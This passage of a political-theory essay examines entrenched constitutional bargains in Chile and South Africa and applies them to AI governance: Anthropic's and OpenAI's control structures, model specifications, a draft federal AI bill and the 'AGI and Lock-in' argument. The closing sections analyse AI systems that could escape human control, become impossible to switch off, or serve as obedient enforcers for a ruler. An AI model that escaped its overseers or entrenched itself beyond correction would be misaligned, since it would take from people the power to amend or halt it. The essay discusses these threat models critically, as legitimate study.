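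Kis answers the point about independent judgment by replacing exact orders with the power to remove or overrule officials after they act. Voters can remove legislators. Legislators can overrule judges by amending the constitution, or can pass a revised law and make the court consider it again. Kis wants amendments to be difficult, but within reach of a broad, lasting coalition.

Waldron answers part of this well by pointing out that Condorcet's theorem, if it favours anyone, favours several hundred legislators over nine judges. He also thinks that courts spend so much effort on precedent and wording that they can overlook what is at stake for the people involved. The choice between legislators and judges then depends on whether the need for votes distorts legislators' decisions about rights more than legal habits distort judges' decisions, and the answer may differ between countries.

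Few outgoing elites could use Kis's defence. He considers judges' authority democratic because elected officials appoint them. But no elected official had appointed Chile's constitutional judges of March 1990, and the new government lacked the votes to change the rules governing their court. An elected president did appoint South Africa's first constitutional judges, so Kis's argument fits them much better.

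### The price of a peaceful exit

Dictators who are deciding whether to leave are unlikely to be moved by theories of self-government. The most practical defence of their locks is that they would not go without them. It rests on four premises:

1. The old rulers could hold on to power, or could at least make their removal bloody.
2. They will leave peacefully only if leaving with guarantees looks better to them than trying to stay.
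3. A simple promise from their opponents is not enough, because the opponents could break it once they are in government.
4. The guarantees will do the public less harm than continued dictatorship or war.

If all four are true, the opposition should accept the bargain even if it thinks the guarantees unjust.

The first two premises are hard to check, because rulers who want concessions have reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight. In 1989, Chile's opposition settled for nine appointed senators after Pinochet's fellow commanders had refused to help him overturn the 1988 plebiscite. With hindsight, the opposition might have held out for more. But Pinochet still commanded the army, and a wrong guess could have led to deaths. It is reasonable to concede something to avoid a danger that may not be real, though less than one would concede to avoid a certain one.

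The third premise explains why outgoing elites ask for vetoes as well as promises. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people would obey a constitutional rule that stands in their way. Madison feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. His solution was to give power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend the rule. Departing generals can reason in the same way and seek a block of seats in parliament so that they can vote against the repeal of their amnesty.

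Levinson adds that reserving seats only moves the problem, since something must also stop the majority from abolishing them. Myanmar's generals had reserved seats and still relied on their troops in 2021. Even where a veto works, the argument supports only a narrow one. Generals who fear prison need a veto over the repeal of their amnesty, but not over a law on schools.

The fourth premise compares harms to different people. When politicians concede an amnesty, torture victims lose the chance to take their case to court. Rules that protect property for decades partly burden people who were children or unborn when the two sides made their deal. A fair reply is that many of these people would also have suffered under a longer dictatorship, but this is convincing only for guarantees that actually shortened the dictatorship.

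Critics also say that nobody has to keep a promise made under threat, just as a man who promises money to a robber owes him nothing once he is safe. Defenders reply that other dictators will fight to the end if they see such promises broken. But an army officer planning a coup may be bolder if he expects a safe retirement. The evidence on what happened to former dictators does not show which effect is larger.

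### What the bargain can justify, and for how long

The bargain justifies only as much as it takes to make the old rulers leave. In the earlier example about Pinochet, staying in power was worth 10 points to him, a failed attempt to stay was worth nothing, leaving without the locks was worth 2 and leaving with them was worth 6. Suppose that a similar dictator would value personal safety at 2 points, protection for his supporters' property at 1 and a lasting veto over legislation at 1, which together make up the difference. If the public finds safety the easiest to grant and the veto the hardest, the smallest sufficient offer depends on his chance of holding on:

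| Chance of holding on | Value of trying | Smallest offer that makes him leave |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | None (leaving is worth 2) |
| 35% | 3.5 | Safety (4) |
| 45% | 4.5 | Safety and property (5) |
| 55% | 5.5 | Safety, property and a lasting veto (6) |
| 65% | 6.5 | No offer is enough |

On these invented figures, the bargain argument supports a lasting veto only if the dictator's chance of keeping power is between 50 and 60 per cent. If it is lower, he would leave in return for a smaller concession, and if it is higher, he would stay even if offered the veto.

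The three guarantees also differ in how long they last. A guarantee of personal safety covers a limited number of people and is no longer needed once they die. Property passes to heirs, so its protection has no natural end, although a rule that requires fair compensation can protect poor owners as well as rich ones. A veto over legislation helps allies who never had anything to fear from the courts, and it restricts every later group of voters.

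An expiry date can make even a veto much less harmful to the public. An ageing dictator cares most about the next few years. If he values each year of protection 15 per cent less than the year before, the first five years provide 56 per cent of the value of permanent protection, and the first ten provide 80 per cent. For the public, a veto that lasts five years rather than fifty means a tenth as many years of obstruction. This applies less to armies, churches and landowning families, which expect to outlive their present members and may hold out for longer protection.

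### The republican objection

Even a veto that does little harm gives some people power over others who did not choose them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, object to this whatever the results. On their view, which Philip Pettit has done most to revive, a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree, because his good treatment depends on the master's mood.

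Even if Chile's designated senators had voted for every reform, voters would still have depended for those reforms on the goodwill of people they could not remove. A republican would say that the senators dominated the voters whether or not they blocked reforms. This explains why the appointed seats were offensive beyond the harm done by the bills the senators blocked.

The objection does not apply to independent judges, even though voters cannot remove them either. Kis's two kinds of control help distinguish them from the designated senators. Judges rule only on the complaints that reach them, and a broad enough elected majority can overrule them, whereas the designated senators voted on every bill, including proposals to abolish their own seats. The objection also does not apply to rights as such. Majorities can dominate minorities, as ethnic Bulgarians did when they wrote rules at the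 expense of Turkish speakers, and an enforceable right is one of the few protections a minority has.

The bargain argument gives the republican a harder problem, because a dictatorship dominates everyone far more thoroughly than nine senators do. A republican can accept the senators as the lesser evil, but only while the dictatorship could plausibly return. Once that danger has gone, nothing outweighs the senators' domination, so the bargain needs a way to end.

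### Four ways to stop a bargain from becoming permanent

The main safeguards differ in what happens if nobody acts:

| Safeguard | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The lock ends | The old rulers can use the time to prepare another one |
| Scheduled review | The lock stays | Those who gain from it may control the review |
| Later ratification | It depends on what the law attaches to a missing or negative vote | Voters may have to choose between two things they dislike |
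| Falling threshold | The lock weakens in steps | A minority can still block everything in the early years |

The American constitution contained an early example of an entrenched clause with an expiry date. To keep South Carolina and Georgia in the union, the framers barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until the same year. Congress then banned the trade from the first day it could. Madison's fear that expiry would bring chaos proved unfounded in this case, because only one clause lapsed and the rest of the constitution stayed in force. But the enslaved people harmed by the bargain had no part in it, and traders brought in tens of thousands more during its last few years.

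An expiry date also ends only the power it applies to. Thai senators' power to vote on the prime minister expired on schedule, but ordinary voters still have no say in who sits in the Senate.

Every twenty years, New York State's voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017 a large majority voted no. This scheduled vote gives each generation roughly the opportunity Jefferson wanted without the gap in government that Madison feared. Portugal's 1976 constitution, as part of a bargain, let the parliament elected in 1980 revise the text, and in 1982 the deputies abolished the council through which military officers had been reviewing laws. A review like this works only if the people whose powers are under review cannot block it, as Chile's designated senators could have helped to do.

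In later ratification, voters decide whether to approve a rule after the old rulers have lost the power to intimidate them. Its value depends on what happens if they vote no. When Chileans rejected two new drafts, the 1980 constitution stayed in force, so people who disliked all three texts had no way to say so. A fairer design would put the inherited rule itself to the vote and state in advance what will replace it if voters reject it.

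A falling threshold suits a danger that fades gradually. Suppose repealing the Blues' tax takes 67 of 100 votes for the first five years, 60 for the next five, and 51 after that. The Blues need 34 seats to block repeal in the first period, 41 in the second, and 50 in the third. If they hold 40 seats, they can protect the tax for five years, but the 60 Greens can repeal it in the sixth. Chile's thresholds also came down, but over more than thirty years and only when enough right-wing legislators agreed. With a schedule, later governments would not have had to make concessions to get that agreement.

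### South Africa's five years of shared power

South Africa used an expiry date and later ratification together. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist and ally of the ANC, proposed a "sunset clause" that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years, along with guarantees for civil servants' jobs or pensions. He argued that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy, which is the first premise of the bargain argument. The National Party had wanted a lasting share of power and a veto in cabinet.

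The interim constitution of 1993 came closer to Slovo's proposal. Until 30 April 1999, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of cabinet posts, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. The cabinet had to look for consensus, but no minority in it had a veto.

In the 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party, whose support was mainly Zulu, 43. Of 27 cabinet posts, the ANC took 18, the National Party six and Inkatha three. De Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. His party had a voice in every decision, but the other two could outvote it by 21 to six, so the republican objection has much less force in South Africa than in Chile.

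The old rulers also could not keep the interim constitution alive by refusing to agree on a new one. The elected assembly had two years to pass a final text by a two-thirds majority. If it had failed, a referendum requiring 60 per cent approval would have followed, and then, if necessary, a new election. On 8 May 1996 the assembly voted 421 to two for a text with no power-sharing beyond 1999. The National Party voted in favour. The next day de Klerk announced that his party would leave the government, three years before it had to, and the government continued without it.

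Other parts of the settlement lasted longer. The interim constitution promised an amnesty for politically motivated crimes, and a 1995 law required each applicant to disclose fully what he had done. Relatives of murdered activists challenged the amnesty because it barred civil suits as well as prosecutions, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996. The property clause has no expiry date, and the ANC failed to amend it in 2021. The clause has a better democratic claim than Chile's protection of water rights had in 1981, because an elected assembly approved it.

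Nobody can show that, without the five-year guarantee, the National Party would have refused to give up power. But the guarantee was only a small burden on the new majority. In June 1999 the party, by then renamed, won only 28 seats. That would still have entitled it to a place in the cabinet under the interim rule, but the rule had lapsed five weeks earlier.

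## Lasting rules written by AI companies and governments

South Africa's guarantee of cabinet seats lapsed after five years, as agreed. Companies that build advanced AI and the governments that oversee them are now writing rules that could last much longer. These rules determine who controls a company, how an AI model should behave, and which level of government may regulate it.

Elster and Hirschl wrote about states, so applying their ideas to AI developers is an inference. But the three questions about entrenched rules apply with little adjustment: whether a rule forbids something its makers would otherwise do, whether it constrains them while they hold power, and who can lift it.

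### Companies that expect to gain power

Chile's junta in 1989 and South Africa's National Party in 1993 were about to lose power, whereas the leading AI companies are growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Legislatures can also still change most of the rules these companies write, because a statute overrides a company's charter.

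The formula for the imaginary Blue Party suggests that a rising company that expects to stay strong should prefer rules that help it now. A lock was worth 10*q* + *b*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of losing power and *b* is the lock's value while its makers still have power. If *q* is only 10 per cent, the lock on the flat tax, with *b* at −4, is worth −2.6, while the ban on subsidies, with *b* at 3, is worth 3.7.

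A rule that restrains a company can help it if customers, staff and officials trust the company more as a result. An independent central bank helps a government in the same way. A rule can also help a company by burdening its competitors, and Hirschl remarks that established firms may favour such rules when they burden new entrants. Suppose an outside audit costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of annual revenue at Anthropic's recent rate of sales, but 20 per cent for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The larger company could sincerely believe in audits and still gain from a law that requires them.

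### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's trust of the same name as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it choose a majority of the board.

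Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could check the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the required majority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an earlier charter set the required majority at 85 per cent of voting power by November 2025.

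The trust's position was less secure in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any three-to-three tie among the six directors. The charter barred anyone from converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

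Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, keeps the trust's right to choose most directors and adds a single Class F share for the seven co-founders. That share will always carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes of stock, Class A, is for sale. The founders will be able to outvote its buyers on any general matter, even if the buyers are unanimous.

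According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), selling more Class A stock will not dilute the founders' majority. A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, so at first any four of them can decide. Without a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A holders.

The filing also changes who can release the company from the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Under the new structure, as Mowshowitz reads it, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees will hold Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described their votes as tie-breakers. Once enough founders have left, the trust will control the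 company.

There is a good argument for this change. Investors might dissolve a trust just when its directors wanted to delay a profitable but dangerous model. Founders and employees at least joined a company with a stated mission. The trust's directors could also overrule or replace the founders who run the company, so the rule restrains the people who made it while they hold power.

The less flattering reading is that the founders are protecting themselves from both the shareholders and the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes are meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. An attempt to overrule the trust would need approval from employees who work for the people proposing it.

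The founders resemble an outgoing elite in one respect. They are about to admit many new voters and will receive their share immediately before the sale is complete, much as constitutional framers could protect property before the poor got the vote. But investors can read the terms and decline to buy, which Chile's voters could not do. People who own no shares may have more reason to complain than investors do, since Anthropic's decisions could affect them greatly and neither the founders nor the trustees answer to them.

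### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit business in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the plan, says the new structure would at best have required directors to balance the charitable mission against shareholders' interests.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, required changes before OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company's charter contains the mission, and directors may consider only that mission on questions of safety and security.

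The Foundation holds its powers through Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) restricts changes that could dilute those powers, such as issuing more Class N shares or letting most other new shares vote on directors. The Foundation's directors and the attorneys general are best placed to release OpenAI from these terms. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control.

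OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the Foundation's control keeps the mission at the centre of the business. The 2024 proposal is strong evidence that this rule forbids something OpenAI would otherwise have done. But state officials insisted on much of the rule, so it is not simply self-restraint. Anthropic created its trust without such pressure, so the trust is better evidence that a company meant to limit itself.

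OpenAI's agreement also shows one way companies differ from societies. A company can make a promise to a state that has the power to enforce it, but the state can also release the company from that promise. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Rules for the models

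Both companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, whose January 2026 version explains the values Claude should have and sets a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the instructions a model may receive and sets some rules that businesses and users cannot override.

Neither document is entrenched. Each company can revise its own text without anyone else's approval, so Anthropic's "constitution" resembles New Zealand's in this respect. Most of the rules also restrict other people rather than the company that wrote them. For example, they stop users from getting help building a weapon.

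Some passages do restrain the company. Claude's constitution tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The *Model Spec* has similar commitments against using OpenAI's models to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life. A model that follows such a rule puts the company's earlier instruction ahead of a later one that conflicts with it, as Ulysses' crew did when they kept him tied to the mast.

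Anthropic, by contrast, trains the models that are meant to follow its rule. It could delete the passage and train a new model without it, and the constitution also asks Claude not to resist legitimate correction. The rule therefore offers little protection against a decision by the whole company. It may be more useful against a few executives or a rogue employee, who could secretly ask a model for help but would find it harder to retrain one without colleagues noticing.

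A law could make these documents firmer. Dean Ball's *Be It Enacted* offers draft legislation that defines a model specification as an "authoritative, and contemporaneous governance document" covering a model's intended behaviour and any constraints its developer has imposed. A company that had to keep such a document accurate could still change its rules, but only in public.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

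Some American states, including California, New York and Illinois, already regulate the most advanced AI models. Technology companies have pressed Congress for a single national law that would override state laws, which is called preemption. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that such laws are most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any one federal rule. The best time to pass one tends to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched.

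In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing confidentially to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

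Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company and its models. The companies could choose and pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main criticisms:

- Evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
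- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but the bill did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- State laws on frontier AI would give way, and states could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Laws on matters such as child safety would survive.
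- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Together, the last two points make the bill hard to reverse. After it passed, even a unanimous state legislature could not restore its lost powers. Congress could amend the law by ordinary legislation, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes, and the president can veto any change. Forty-one senators could therefore preserve the rules, much as the Blues could preserve their flat tax while in opposition.

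A rival House draft from June contained a weaker form of the same lock. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for only three years and left state laws on model use in place.

Like Anthropic, another frontier developer gave preemption a lot of attention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed that developer's blueprint for regulation and found that it specified preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring whether a model was dangerous.

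### Anthropic's reply, and what the bill would bind

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft merely translated part of the company's published proposals into legislative language. He said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to make the states' role clearer. The thresholds for harm came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse of the power to block them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI accidents could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

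Amodei went further in a December post, reproduced in translation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) ("Training Claude while putting the brakes on AI"). He accepted that the draft's preemption was too broad, and said he had not read the text because it was never a serious attempt to pass a complete bill. He wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He also defended the role of courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will may become lax, while one that has to justify itself to a judge will work more carefully.

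The draft is comparable to the cases Hirschl describes because it would move decisions from elected state legislatures to federal courts. Hashim expects stronger state laws soon, after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI, so developers may expect to lose influence over lawmakers. But Anthropic does not appoint federal judges and cannot count on their sympathy, so insurance theory fits better. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted, and such a company would value even a neutral court.

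Unlike the junta's law on schools, the bill would bind its author from the start. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research to be good. But the bill would also free Anthropic from state laws and make it harder for the government to block the company's models.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. His request may be less sinister than it sounds. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend six months testing a new model. If both test, each gets 6 points, and if both rush, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would vote for a law that made them test, since each would then get 6 points instead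 of 4.

Such a law binds its supporters and their rivals at once, as the rules among Chile's four commanders did. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. That position can look evasive, but a law that also binds rivals explains it. The same law could still hurt a small company that had no part in writing it.

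Amodei says he studied the economics of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, and concluded that critics were mostly wrong to apply it to AI. He also concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias. Anthropic's later conduct will be better evidence than either statement. If the company supports a bill that lets states go further than Congress and lets the Commerce Department raise its standards, it will be much harder to argue that the company seeks regulation for its own benefit.

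### The White House accord

The companies have also accepted commitments without a law. In September 2026 several of them signed an accord with the White House.

The accord is voluntary, so it entrenches little. Companies have some reason to stay in it, since leaving would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, and staying might earn them some trust. The accord could still affect later governments if lawmakers treated it as a reason not to pass stronger laws.

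| Rule | Forbids what its makers would otherwise do? | Bites while they hold power? | Who can release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Possibly, since its directors can overrule the founders | Yes | Founders and employees together |
| Anthropic founders' share | No | Only on other shareholders | The founders, until enough of them leave |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | Yes, judging by the 2024 proposal | Yes | The Foundation's directors and the attorneys general |
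| Claude's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* | In a few passages | Mostly on models and users | Each company alone |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In part, but it also protects them | Yes, along with rivals and states | Congress |
| White House accord | Not firmly, since it is voluntary | Yes | Any company that withdraws |

### Could AI hold a society to its word?

People can revise or repeal every rule in the table. Elster thought this was true of societies in general, because nothing outside a society can hold it to a promise as a bank can hold a saver. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, could change this. Their argument has three steps:

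1. *Preserving the rule.* Computers can copy information and correct errors in the copies almost without limit. They could store a written text and also an AI system that understands in detail what its authors valued.
2. *Carrying it out.* AI systems with those values could do the work of officials, judges and soldiers. Their makers could test them in simulated situations, and restore them from the original copy if their values drifted.
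3. *Preventing disruption.* If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, no rebel or foreign army would be strong enough to remove it.

They conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. No constitution so far has lasted nearly that long. A constitution with a 5 per cent chance of changing each year has about an even chance of surviving unchanged for 13 or 14 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

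Finnveden and colleagues list past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. Several attempts at entrenchment described earlier failed for such reasons. Constitutions inherited from a dictator change much more often after he dies, but an AI system need not die. Pinochet could not annul the 1988 vote because the other commanders refused to help him. A ruler whose soldiers were all copies of one obedient AI system would not need the help of other commanders.

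The argument also bears on Waldron's objection that judges, unlike Ulysses' crew, must decide what vague words mean in cases nobody foresaw. If the institution had preserved an AI system with the framers' outlook, it could consult that system about what the words mean. This would keep the rule closer to what its framers meant, but it would also make Jefferson's complaint about government by the dead more literally true, because a system with the framers' outlook would help interpret the rule after they died.

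### Objections to the argument

Most of the argument depends on building AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which developers cannot yet do with confidence. A small error in the original values would be very hard to correct later, so an institution might preserve values that nobody chose. Finnveden and colleagues argue about what AGI would make feasible and do not claim that such an institution would be good.

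The third step may be harder than the other two. Countries that distrust one another would have to agree on the values and hand over enough force to defend them, or one country would have to defeat the rest. If several AI-run institutions survived, they would compete, and the ones that adapted might overtake those that kept their original rules.

Even writers who take lock-in seriously have found it hard to establish. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* calls it one of the weakest points in his case that this century could shape the very long run. He describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies some of the detail he lacked, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

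Elster could also ask whether the AI system is outside the society. While people control its chips and electricity, a majority that wants to break its promise can and will switch it off. The system becomes independent only when nobody can stop it. It would then bind people who never agreed to the rule, and after a few generations nobody alive would have agreed to it. Sánchez-Cuenca would call this a transitive commitment, even if the founding generation had meant to bind itself.

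However, an AI enforcer could be limited to protecting the procedures for changing policies, such as regular elections and an honest count, which is the kind of binding Holmes defends. It could also enforce an expiry date on its own authority. But a group that expected to lose power would probably ask it to protect the group's own interests instead.
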